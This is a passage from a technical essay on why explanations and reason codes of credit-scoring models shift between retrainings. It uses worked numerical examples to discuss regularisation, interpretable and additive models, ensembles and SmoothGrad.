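where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Under L2, an even split is cheapest, because 1² + 1² is half of 2² + 0². The minimum gives each column a weight of 2/2.1, or 0.952. Under L1, the penalty for positive weights is just their sum, so both parts of the formula depend only on the sum. The minimum fixes that sum at 1.95 and leaves the split open. Weights of (1.95, 0), (0, 1.95) and (1, 0.95) are equally good, and which one the lender gets depends on details of the software.

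L2 therefore puts half the weight on a column that played no part in producing the outcome, while L1 may put all of the weight on that column or none. Either way, the weights describe the fitted model exactly, so the explanation is faithful to the model, but it can be wrong about what produced the outcome.

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose two columns have a correlation of 0.99, and their covariances with the outcome (how strongly each moves with it) are 2.00 and 1.98. In the next month's data, noise reverses the two figures.

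| Covariances with the outcome | L1 weights | L2 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 and 1.98 | 1.95 and 0 | 1.04 and 0.86 |
| 1.98 and 2.00 | 0 and 1.95 | 0.86 and 1.04 |

The L1 explanation has changed completely, while each L2 weight has moved by only 0.18. But the features have also swapped order under L2, because it gives them nearly equal weights. Under either penalty, a letter that lists only the top feature would list a different one each month.

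The lender could avoid this by using one reason code for both columns. For features that are harder to merge, *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) suggests reporting several models. If two features matter and each has a close substitute, reporting all four equally stable two-feature models is more natural than picking one or putting all four features into a single model.

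### What the sparsity theorem rules out

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that sparsity and stability conflict in general. They use a strict definition called uniform stability. A learning algorithm has a uniform stability bound β if, for every training set S, every case i in it and every possible new case z,

|loss on z after training on S − loss on z after training on S without i| ≤ β

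A useful bound shrinks as the training set grows. For ridge regression, it shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training cases. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that the Lasso's bound need not shrink at all. The bound cannot be smaller than the largest error the Lasso could make, using half the features, on a case whose true outcome is zero. This result requires that the possible datasets include some in which every feature column appears twice, and that the two copies can differ in a further case.

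The two utilisation columns show how the proof works. If we add one borrower whose first column is 0, second column is 1 and outcome is 0, L1 puts all the weight on the first column and correctly predicts 0 for her. If we then remove her from the training data, the weights (0, 1.95) are again among the best solutions, and they predict 1.95 for her. The size of this jump doesn't depend on the number of other borrowers. Under L2, removing her moves her prediction from 0.905 to 0.952 if she was one of 100 borrowers, and only from 0.947 to 0.952 if she was one of 1,000.

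The 2012 theorem extends this from the Lasso to any algorithm that meets a certain sparsity condition. It is a worst-case result, so one awkward dataset can break the bound, and a particular lender's sparse model may still be stable on its own data. The 2008 paper also proves that the Lasso is consistent, meaning that its prediction error approaches that of the best linear model as data accumulate, provided the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate. The two results are compatible, partly because the consistency proof assumes a kind of data distribution that excludes exact copies.

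The theorem also concerns predictions, and as the March and April models showed, reasons can change when predictions do not.

Sparse solutions can be stable when the choice of features is clear. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) studies a related method that represents each input as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. The combination is stable under small changes to the dictionary if the patterns are sufficiently distinct, every pattern in use has a weight well above zero, and every unused pattern is far from being included. A lender could run a similar check on a Lasso model. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, a column gets a weight once its association with the remaining error exceeds the penalty strength of 0.1. The excluded column's association was 0.099, just below that threshold.

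### The penalty strength also changes the reasons

L2 has a single best solution for given data and a given penalty strength, but *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows how much a model's reasons can depend on that strength. The data were tumour and normal tissue samples from a public cancer database, described by the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways. For each split, Bensmail fitted 100 logistic regression models with an L2 penalty that differed only in penalty strength, for 10,000 models in total.

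Accuracy averaged 98.4%, and strongly regularised models were only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly regularised ones. The genes with the highest attributions changed much more. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions under strong regularisation, but never under weak regularisation. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions under strong regularisation and 87 under weak. The top-50 lists for the strongest and weakest regularisation shared about 34 genes.

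Strengthening an L2 penalty can change the order in which a model ranks its features. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 and true weights of 1 each, while a third is uncorrelated with them and has a true weight of 1.5. With a penalty strength of 0.1, L2 gives weights of 0.95, 0.95 and 1.36, so the third feature ranks first. With a strength of 10, the weights are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.14, so it ranks last. A strong penalty makes each weight roughly proportional to the feature's covariance with the outcome, and when two features are correlated, each one's covariance includes part of the other's effect.

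Correlation may also explain the gene results, but Bensmail does not claim to have shown this. Duplicating an informative signal in artificial data produced similar disagreement. Compressing the genes into uncorrelated components removed the disagreement in the gene results, but it also discarded much of the data.

The explanations did not form clearly separate clusters. LIME explanations fell into two groups in every split of the patients, but the number of groups under SHAP ranged from two to six. With both methods, the explanation changed gradually with the strength, and most of the change occurred within the range analysts normally search.

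Analysts often fit models over a grid of strengths and average the explanations. Bensmail simulated this with two grids whose centres differed by a factor of 1,000. The models' average accuracy differed by 0.06 points between the grids. After excluding genes common to both ends of the range, the two grids' ten-gene shortlists shared only 2.4 genes on average.

The study did not test L1, and a lender usually has far fewer than 1,000 features. Bensmail has also filed patent applications on the analysis method. Still, many lenders could face the same problem, because a pipeline that chooses a new penalty strength at each retraining can change the reasons even if the borrowers have not changed. Keeping the strength fixed between retrainings would remove that source of variation, though the choice of strength would still be partly arbitrary.

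### The case for models that explain themselves

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, by which she means models that are too complicated to follow or that their owners keep secret. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones.

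An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, might use race and match its predictions fairly well. A defendant would then be told that race was the reason, although the original model never used it. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the model itself, which makes it "faithful to what the model actually computes".

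The argument that explanations must be wrong applies more directly to LIME, which approximates the model, than to exact SHAP values, which summarise it. Rudin objects that summaries can leave out too much to show how the model uses its information.

She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Complex and simple methods, she writes, often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff enter each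 of 130 answers with a 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Readable models can also help analysts improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that, under such a rule, black boxes would rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions.

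### Faithful, but to which model?

Rudin makes a strong case that interpretable models give faithful explanations, but not that those explanations are stable, because a readable model is still only one member of a Rashomon set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) repeats the statistician Leo Breiman's question of how anyone can tell which of the competing explanations is correct. The March and April models are both short enough to print on a postcard, but reading them doesn't show which one gives the correct explanation.

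Finding the best possible sparse model does not solve the problem either. The method behind the three-rule list minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose two three-rule lists, A and B, have errors of 20.0% and 20.1% in March, and 20.1% and 20.0% in April. The algorithm returns the best list each time, A in March and B in April, so a difference of 0.1 points changes the stated reasons.

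Like the decision tree mentioned earlier, rules also have sharp cut-offs that may be hard to defend. Rudin's list predicts arrest for a man of 20 with no prior offences, but not for the same man at 21.

Changing the type of model may also change the explanations. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) points out that explanations might be stable across neural networks and across tree models, yet differ between the two groups. A lender that tests stability only by retraining the same type of model would miss this difference.

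An interpretable model does make these changes easier to notice. If the weight on debt ratio rises from 4 to 6 in a month, an analyst can see it immediately and ask why. With a black box, the analyst would first have to work out whether the model or the explainer had changed.

### Additive models

Additive models allow more flexibility than a list of rules or a set of fixed weights, and remain fairly easy to read. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

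g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

For a lender, g is usually the log-odds of default, and each curve gives the risk points for one feature. The utilisation curve might be flat up to 70% and then climb steeply. Each applicant's points come directly from the curves, which removes the explainer variation that Hwang and colleagues measured in SHAP.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, builds each feature's curve from many small decision trees. It can also include terms for pairs of features, which can make reason codes ambiguous. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) notes that points can move between a feature's own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction. Suppose an applicant has 0.5 points for high utilisation, 0.6 for a high debt ratio and 0.4 for having both. An equivalent model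 could give her 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Her total is 1.5 either way, but her main reason switches from debt ratio to utilisation. EBMs prevent this with a step called purification, which moves everything that belongs to a single feature into that feature's curve, so that only one division is possible. The reasons then depend on a fixed convention as well as on the model's predictions.

Correlated features can still affect the curves. In ordinary boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the choice between correlated features is close to arbitrary, and credit can concentrate on one of them as boosting proceeds. Changing the random seed, learning rate or tree depth can then swap their SHAP ranks with little effect on accuracy.

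EBMs train on one feature at a time, in rotation. If each step corrects 1% of the remaining error, two identical features end up with 50.25% and 49.75% of the credit. As with L2, the scores are steady, the two features nearly tie for first place, and a feature that may have no effect on the outcome still gets credit.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, point out that measuring the uncertainty of the curves directly normally requires refitting the model on many resampled datasets. This takes a lot of computation and makes it "hard to know which features truly matter". They replace the usual sum of trees with a moving average, and prove that the predictions then approach a normal distribution as the data grow, which allows statistical inference without the refitting. The squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), so eight times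 as much data cuts it to a quarter. A lender could use these error bands to check whether the difference between two reasons is larger than the noise.

Recent evidence on the accuracy of interpretable models is fairly favourable. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as comparable to leading black-box methods such as XGBoost and random forests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. That ranking may not apply to lending, because predicting default is usually a yes-or-no classification task. Methods that explicitly searched for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

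Some of what makes EBMs accurate also makes them harder to read. Older additive models used smooth curves, and *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) attributes the better performance of EBMs to the finer detail they can capture. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in EBMs are often too irregular to check against subject knowledge. His alternative restricts each pair to a simple bump-shaped surface. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. A lender that wants terms its credit officers can check may therefore have to give up a little accuracy.

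### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect. A lender might require that, with everything else equal, more late payments never lower the risk score:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ has more late payments than x and is otherwise identical

Rudin gives monotonicity as an example of knowledge that can be built into a model. A monotonicity constraint also protects applicants from absurd reasons. Without a penalty or constraint, the two identical utilisation columns could have weights of 5 and −3, since only their sum of 2 affects the fit. The lender might then tell an applicant that one of her utilisation figures was too low. Requiring both weights to be non-negative keeps each between 0 and 2.

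In an additive model, the constraint also removes small dips from the curves. Suppose four equal-sized bands of utilisation, from lowest to highest, have estimated risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The closest curve that never falls replaces both middle risks with 0.45. If the dip was noise, removing it will probably make next month's curve more similar to this one.

If the dip was real, the constraint makes the model less accurate. People who never use their cards might default more often than people who use them lightly, for example because some have little experience of managing credit. A model whose predicted risk could only rise with utilisation would miss this, and its explanations would be stable and faithful to the model but wrong about those borrowers' risk.

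A monotonicity constraint also doesn't determine which correlated features get the weight when they all push risk in the same direction. Weights of (1.95, 0) and (0, 1.95) both satisfy the constraint, as do the March and April models, whose weights are all positive.

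## Do ensembles give more consistent reasons?

A lender can train several models and combine their outputs. This ensemble usually makes steadier predictions than a single model, and its averaged attributions change less when the lender retrains. However, averaging over random seeds cannot remove variation that comes from the training data, and it can hide disagreement among the models.

### The same decisions with unrelated slopes

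Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can give every case the same label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. They take any yes-or-no classifier and almost any other continuous, bounded function, and build a new classifier with the labels of the first and the gradients of the second.

For example, suppose a lender refuses everyone with card utilisation above 50%, and the other function is the debt ratio, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new score is the debt ratio plus 0.1 for applicants above the cut-off, which is always positive, and the debt ratio minus 1.1 for everyone else, which is always negative. If a positive score means refusal, every applicant gets the same decision as before. Adding a constant does not change a slope, so a gradient explanation now gives 0 for utilisation and 1 for debt ratio,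 although utilisation alone determines every decision.

This score would jump at the cut-off, so the proof makes it continuous by multiplying it by a factor that shrinks to zero at the boundary, within an arbitrarily thin band. The gradients reveal the role of utilisation only inside that band. Integrated gradients would do better here, because a path from an approved baseline to a refused applicant crosses the band, where the score rises by about 1.2, and the method attributes that increase to utilisation.

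The theorem is about labels rather than scores, because two models with identical scores everywhere would also have identical gradients. It shows only that models with matching labels and different gradients exist, and ordinary training might never produce them. So Black and colleagues trained 500 small neural networks on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed, and compared the gradients of 24 networks at a time. One dataset, Taiwanese Credit, covers 30,000 people, far more than German Credit. The warfarin dataset covers 4,819 patients, and the networks predict whether each needs a low, medium or high dose of this blood thinner.

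| Share of top five features in common | German Credit | Taiwanese Credit | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same case, two networks with different seeds | 27% | 76% | 67% |
| Two different cases, one network | 20% | 55% | 37% |
| Same case, one training case removed | 49% | 91% | 92% |

On German Credit, changing the seed altered an applicant's top features almost as much as switching to a different applicant. Removing a single borrower from the training data while keeping the seed fixed replaced about half of the top features. Networks trained on the Taiwanese data had far more top features in common. But even different people shared 55% of their top features there, so much of the overlap probably comes from features that matter for nearly everyone.

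### How much averaging removes

If a lender trains M models on the same data with independent seeds and averages their attributions, the chance effects of the seeds partly cancel. Across retrainings on new data, the variance of the averaged attribution is

variance = data part + (seed part / M)

The data part is the variation that would remain if the lender averaged over every possible seed, because each new sample of borrowers differs from the last. Suppose a single model's attribution has a variance of 1.0, with 0.3 from the data and 0.7 from the seed. Averaging 15 models lowers the variance to 0.3 + 0.7/15, or about 0.35. More models bring it closer to 0.3 but never below. To reduce the data part, the lender would need more data or a training method that responds less to the sample.

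The consistency of reason codes depends on how often the top two features swap places. Suppose these are the variances of the gap between the attributions for utilisation and debt ratio, and that the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 in favour of utilisation.

| Models averaged | Variance of the gap | Chance that debt ratio comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 23% |
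| 15 | 0.35 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 18% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few models. If the average gap were zero, debt ratio would come first half the time however many models the lender averaged. Averaging the March and April models produces such a tie. The averaged weights are 2.5 for utilisation and 5 for debt ratio, so each factor contributes exactly 1.0 point to the applicant's score.

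Experiments confirm that averaging helps. Black and colleagues report that ensembles roughly doubled the average agreement between attributions across datasets on their main measures. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Ley, Tang and colleagues also found that ensembles gave significantly more similar explanations on five financial datasets.

The explainer's randomness, which Hwang and colleagues measured in SHAP, is a third source of variance. If a lender runs SHAP separately on 15 models and averages the results, it also divides the explainer's variance by 15. Running SHAP once on the combined model does not reduce that variance.

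### Which models go into the average?

An ensemble averages only over the choices that differ between its members. A random seed usually controls several of these choices at once. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates three of them: the network's initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. In each setting, the researchers trained 100 networks for each of the three, varying only that one, and another 100 varying all three together.

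On three tabular datasets, networks generally agreed least about the top features when they started from different weights. Varying everything at once produced similar results. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more, in both their explanations and their predictions. If a lender started every member of its ensemble from the same weights, the members could agree closely, but the reasons could still change when the lender retrained from new weights. The source of variation mattered less on images, and the study included no credit or medical data.

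The size of a Rashomon set was a poor predictor of how much its models disagreed. On the tabular data, changing the data order or dropout often left more networks within the accuracy tolerance than changing the initial weights did, but those networks disagreed less about individual cases. A lender therefore cannot judge how arbitrary its reasons are by counting the good models.

Most ensembles also leave larger choices fixed. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) distinguish between choices that developers make intentionally, by convention and arbitrarily. The random seed is an arbitrary choice, whereas using a popular type of model without checking that it suits the task is a conventional one. An ensemble over seeds averages out the arbitrary choice but keeps the conventional one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares types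 of model that make matching predictions and proposes a reliability score based on how consistent their explanations are for each case. Even within one type, it matters which models are averaged. In the gene-panel study, averages over two ranges of penalty strength produced different shortlists.

### Voting and abstaining

Combining models by vote makes decisions more consistent, but when the vote is close, another ensemble can still produce the opposite decision. Black and colleagues address this with selective ensembles, which abstain when the vote is too close.

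Each model votes for a label. A statistical test then gives the probability of a vote at least this lopsided if the two leading labels were equally likely. If that probability is at most α, which the researchers usually set at 0.05, the ensemble returns the winning label. Otherwise it abstains, and a lender could pass the application to an employee.

With ten models, a vote of 9 to 1 passes the test (probability 0.021) and a vote of 8 to 2 fails (0.109). Fifteen models need at least 12 votes for one label, and twenty need 15. Five models can never pass, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 0.0625. The five-model ensembles in the experiments abstained on every case. For any case, the method guarantees that the chance of returning a label other than the one that training procedure most often produces is at most α.

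The researchers compared 24 single models, 24 ordinary ensembles and 24 selective ensembles on each dataset, with these results for different seeds:

| | German Credit | Taiwanese Credit | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where at least two single models disagree | 57.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| Same, for ordinary ten-model ensembles | 23.4% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Same, for selective ten-model ensembles | 0% | 0% | 0% |
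| Abstentions with ten models | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Abstentions with twenty models | 16.5% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Selective ensembles removed every conflicting prediction. They abstained on a modest share of cases in the two larger datasets and a large share in German Credit. The abstentions were mainly on difficult cases. Based on the published accuracies, the ten-model selective ensembles were right on about 81% of the German Credit cases they decided, while an ordinary majority vote would have been right on only about 58% of the cases where they abstained.

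The table counts a conflict only when two ensembles make different predictions, so its zeros don't cover cases that one ensemble decides and another passes to staff. Suppose 80% of the models that a lender's training procedure could produce would refuse a certain applicant. A ten-model selective ensemble would then refuse her 38% of the time and abstain 62% of the time, with a negligible chance of approving her. Two such ensembles would treat her differently in 47% of comparisons, but the study's measure would count none of these as conflicts.

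Ensembles also abstained more often for some groups than others. On German Credit, the ten-model ensembles abstained on 33% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones. If staff reviews are slower or stricter than the model, these abstentions would disadvantage younger applicants more.

Selective ensembles gave more consistent explanations than ordinary ensembles, most noticeably on the German Credit dataset. Part of the difference comes from leaving out applicants whose cases are unstable. Those applicants still need someone else to give them a decision and a reason.

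Counting votes also leaves out how confident each model is. If ten models all estimate the probability of default at 0.51 and the cut-off is 0.50, the vote is unanimous, although a tiny change could reverse it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) proposes a consistency score that would be low in such a case. The score combines the ensemble's margin, which is how clearly the ensemble favours one label, with how much each model's output varies under small changes to the input. Cases with low scores go to a human expert.

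In tests on language models, including some adapted to classify tabular data, ensembles let far fewer wrong predictions escape review than single models did, and sent only moderately more cases to experts. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, a small ensemble's scores approach those of the whole Rashomon set as models are added. They caution that models can agree and all be wrong, which no measure of consistency alone would catch.

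### What does an averaged explanation describe?

An averaged explanation is faithful to an averaged model if the explanation method is linear, meaning that explaining the average of several models gives the same result as averaging their explanations. Gradients and integrated gradients are linear, as are exact SHAP values calculated with the same background data. The lender also has to explain the same quantity it averages. If it averages probabilities of default but explains log-odds, the two results no longer match.

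When an ensemble decides by majority vote, the average of its models' attributions may not explain the decision. Suppose two models score an applicant 0.1 points above the cut-off for refusal, mainly because of her card utilisation, and a third scores her 2.0 points below it, mainly because of her long credit history. The vote is two to one for refusal, but her average score is 0.6 points below the cut-off, so the averaged attributions explain why an averaged model would approve her. A lender that decides by vote but takes its reasons from the average could therefore give her reasons that don't explain its refusal.

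In Black and colleagues' selective ensembles, the members vote on the label, while the attributions average the members' gradients towards the winning label. Requiring nine in ten members to agree should make serious mismatches between the attributions and the vote less common, but it doesn't make the attributions an exact account of the vote.

Attributions can also cancel when they are averaged. Suppose that having many credit accounts adds 1.0 point to an applicant's risk score in five of ten models and subtracts 1.0 in the other five. The mean attribution is zero, the same as for a feature that none of the models use. This correctly describes the averaged model, where the applicant's number of accounts has no net effect on the score. But someone who read it as evidence about borrowers would conclude that the number of accounts is irrelevant, even though it is important in every model and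 only the direction of its effect differs. The averaged explanation could also be very stable, since another ten models with a similar split would also average close to zero.

Black and colleagues found such conflicts among the German Credit networks, where some features counted towards a prediction in some models and against it in others.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* recommends publishing every averaged attribution with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation across models or how often each feature appears in the top k. In the example, the standard deviation would be 1.0 for the number of accounts and zero for the unused feature. The paper also advises treating cases with substantial disagreement as uncertain, instead of giving them a single unqualified explanation.

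Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, treat disagreement between models as useful information. They group equally accurate models by their explanations, then build an ensemble from models whose explanations contrast. Agreement among these models on a new case gives extra confidence in the prediction, while disagreement suggests that the case may not resemble the training data. They report AUC gains of 0.20 or more in some settings where many models perform well. Averaging the ensemble's explanations would discard the differences they used to choose its members.

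### Reporting a range of reasons

A lender could also report how much a feature's importance varies across the good models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a measure of this, model class reliance, in 2019. As Zuin and Veloso describe it, one shuffles a feature's values between cases and records how much each model's error increases. The measure is the range from the lowest to the highest increase among the models in the Rashomon set. If the lowest increase is well above zero, every good model relies on the feature, but if it is zero, at least one good model can do without it.

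The same idea can apply to one applicant. Any weighted average of the March and April models gives the refused applicant her total of 2.3 points. Utilisation and debt ratio each contribute between 0.8 and 1.2 points, and late payments always contribute 0.3. The lender could say confidently that late payments mattered least across these models, but it could not say which of the other two mattered more.

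A range of importance depends on its most extreme models and on the accuracy tolerance ε that decides which models count as good. Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, show that the range can also change considerably when the data change. Both the size of the Rashomon set and the range of importance were unstable across bootstrap samples, which are new datasets made by drawing cases at random from the original with replacement.

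An alternative is to find the good models for each bootstrap sample, calculate a feature's importance in every model, and combine the results into a distribution. An analyst can then report the average importance and an interval, such as the middle half of the values. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that the method works with almost any measure of importance and gives much more stable results.

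This method measures the data part of the variance, which an ensemble trained on one dataset leaves out. If the seed part is 0.7 and the data part is 0.3, the spread among a lender's own models would include only the 0.7, so it would understate how much the reasons could change next month.

The method is harder to use with neural networks. Analysts can list every good model for some simple types, such as sparse decision trees, but for a neural network they can only train a sample of models and hope it is representative. The method also measures importance over all cases, so to explain a single refusal, a lender would still have to do a calculation like the one for the refused applicant.

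### Making the models agree

Averaging or voting leaves the individual models unchanged. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, 2026) instead edit the models' predictions until they agree. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, repeatedly takes the pairs of models that disagree most and finds cases in a validation set where one model's predictions are clearly higher than the other's. It then corrects whichever model fits the known outcomes less well in those cases.

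Suppose that for one such group of borrowers, model A predicts a 70% chance of default and model B predicts 40%. Half of them defaulted, and the average prediction of all the models is 52%. Model A has the larger error, so the method moves it towards both the actual rate and the average. If the two have equal weight, the correction is

0.5 × (0.50 − 0.70) + 0.5 × (0.52 − 0.70) = −0.19

and model A now predicts 51%. The method keeps a correction only if it reduces the model's error on the group by a set amount, and then applies it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

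Haghighat and colleagues tested this on sets of 25 good models of several types, including logistic regression, tree ensembles and neural networks. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Reconciliation reduced the disagreement rate by 99.7% on Adult and 99.8% on COMPAS. Compared with simple averaging, accuracy rose by 0.3% on Adult and fell by 0.7% on COMPAS.

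They did not test whether the explanations also agreed, and there is reason to doubt that gradient explanations would. Each correction adds a constant to a model's predictions within a region, so the model's gradients there do not change. The arbitrary-gradient construction used the same step to combine one model's labels with another function's gradients. Two reconciled models could therefore predict nearly the same probability of default for an applicant while their gradient explanations emphasize different features.

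The researchers suggest training one simple, interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions, a technique called distillation. A lender that deployed this model would have no explanations to average, but the model's reasons could still change when the lender retrained it, as with any interpretable model.

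## Can a stable explanation be wrong?

An explanation can become more stable and less accurate at the same time. This happens easily when an explainer averages over nearby inputs, because the average describes those inputs as a group, while the lender's model scores one applicant. Researchers have proved that such averaging can make explanations more faithful and that it can make them less faithful. Both results hold, mainly because they use different definitions of faithfulness.

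### A threshold at 0.43

Suppose that part of a lender's risk score depends on the debt ratio x in this way:

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.43)

A debt ratio up to 0.43 adds nothing to the score. Above that, the score rises one for one with the ratio, so the slope is 0 for an applicant at 0.40 and 1 for an applicant at 0.46.

SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, is a common way to steady such an explanation. It is an add-on to existing gradient methods, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes an attribution for every copy and averages the results:

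SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + z), where z is normal noise with standard deviation σ

In the example, a noisy copy has a slope of 1 if it is above 0.43 and 0 if it is below, so the average slope is the share of copies above 0.43. With σ = 0.1, that share is 38% for the first applicant and 62% for the second.

| Debt ratio | True slope | Averaged slope | Original score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
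| 0.40 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 0.46 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.057 |

The gap between the two explanations has shrunk from 1 to 0.24, but each is now off by 0.38. The applicant at 0.40 would be told that her debt ratio is raising her score, even though paying off debt would not lower it.

If the lender deployed the averaged score instead, the slopes of its model would be exactly 0.38 and 0.62, but both applicants' scores would rise by 0.027.

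An explanation can describe the model faithfully and still be wrong about borrowers. If default risk does start to rise at 0.43, perhaps because other lenders stop refinancing people above that ratio, the averaged model is wrong and its faithful explanation contains the same error. If risk rises gradually and the sharp bend is an accident of training, the averaged slopes may describe borrowers more accurately than the original ones.

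### When averaging makes an explanation more faithful

The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues depends on how large the tested changes to the input are. For the applicant at 0.46, these are the average squared errors, multiplied by 10,000, when her debt ratio moves up or down by a given amount:

| Change in debt ratio | True slope (1) | Averaged, σ = 0.1 (0.62) | Averaged, σ = 1 (0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
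| ±0.01 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| ±0.05 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| ±0.10 | 24.5 | 12.4 | 14.2 |

The true slope is exact for tiny changes, so averaging only adds error there. Moderate averaging halves the error for changes of 0.10, which carry her across the threshold. If she cuts her ratio from 0.46 to 0.36, her score falls by 0.03, while the true slope implies a fall of 0.10 and the moderately averaged slope a fall of 0.06. Averaging ten times as widely is worse than moderate averaging in every row.

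Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their bound is

infidelity after averaging ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity at nearby points

C₁ is small when the model responds to a given change in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood but the explanations vary a lot. C₂ is small when the errors of neighbouring explanations cancel out. For example, with C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.3, averaging at least halves the infidelity. If C₂ is 0.8 instead, the upper bound is 1.33 times the original infidelity, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

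The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the bound only makes sense when C₁ is below 1/4, where the denominator is positive. In the threshold example, with σ = 0.1 and changes of ±0.10, C₁ is at least 0.51, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Averaging still helps in that example, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A developer would do better to measure the infidelity directly.

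SmoothGrad never worsened the sensitivity or infidelity of the gradient explanations that Yeh and colleagues report, but the size of the benefit varied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it about halved the max-sensitivity of the gradient multiplied by the image (1.16 to 0.59) but hardly changed its infidelity (0.25 to 0.24).

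### When it makes an explanation less faithful

*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) argues that making an explanation method more robust may make it less faithful, and proves that SmoothGrad has this trade-off. Much of the difference from Yeh and colleagues comes from how Tan and Tian define faithfulness. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with normally distributed noise and ordinary distance, Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to the squared distance between the explanation and the model's gradient. The gradient is therefore perfectly faithful by definition, and any averaging that changes it counts as a loss of faithfulness.

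Yeh and colleagues prove that as the tested changes shrink, the explanation with the lowest infidelity becomes the gradient. A gradient-matching test therefore corresponds to the top row of the table, where averaging hurts, while their own experiments are closer to the bottom row. An auditor who wants to know what the model does at exactly 0.46 should use a gradient-matching test. Someone advising the applicant on a large repayment should instead measure infidelity, using changes of about the size she is considering.

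Some errors are serious even by a much looser standard. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) require only that a feature's score have the right sign close to the input, so a small increase in a feature with a positive score should raise the output. The averaged explanation fails this standard at 0.40, where it gives a positive score to a feature that has no local effect.

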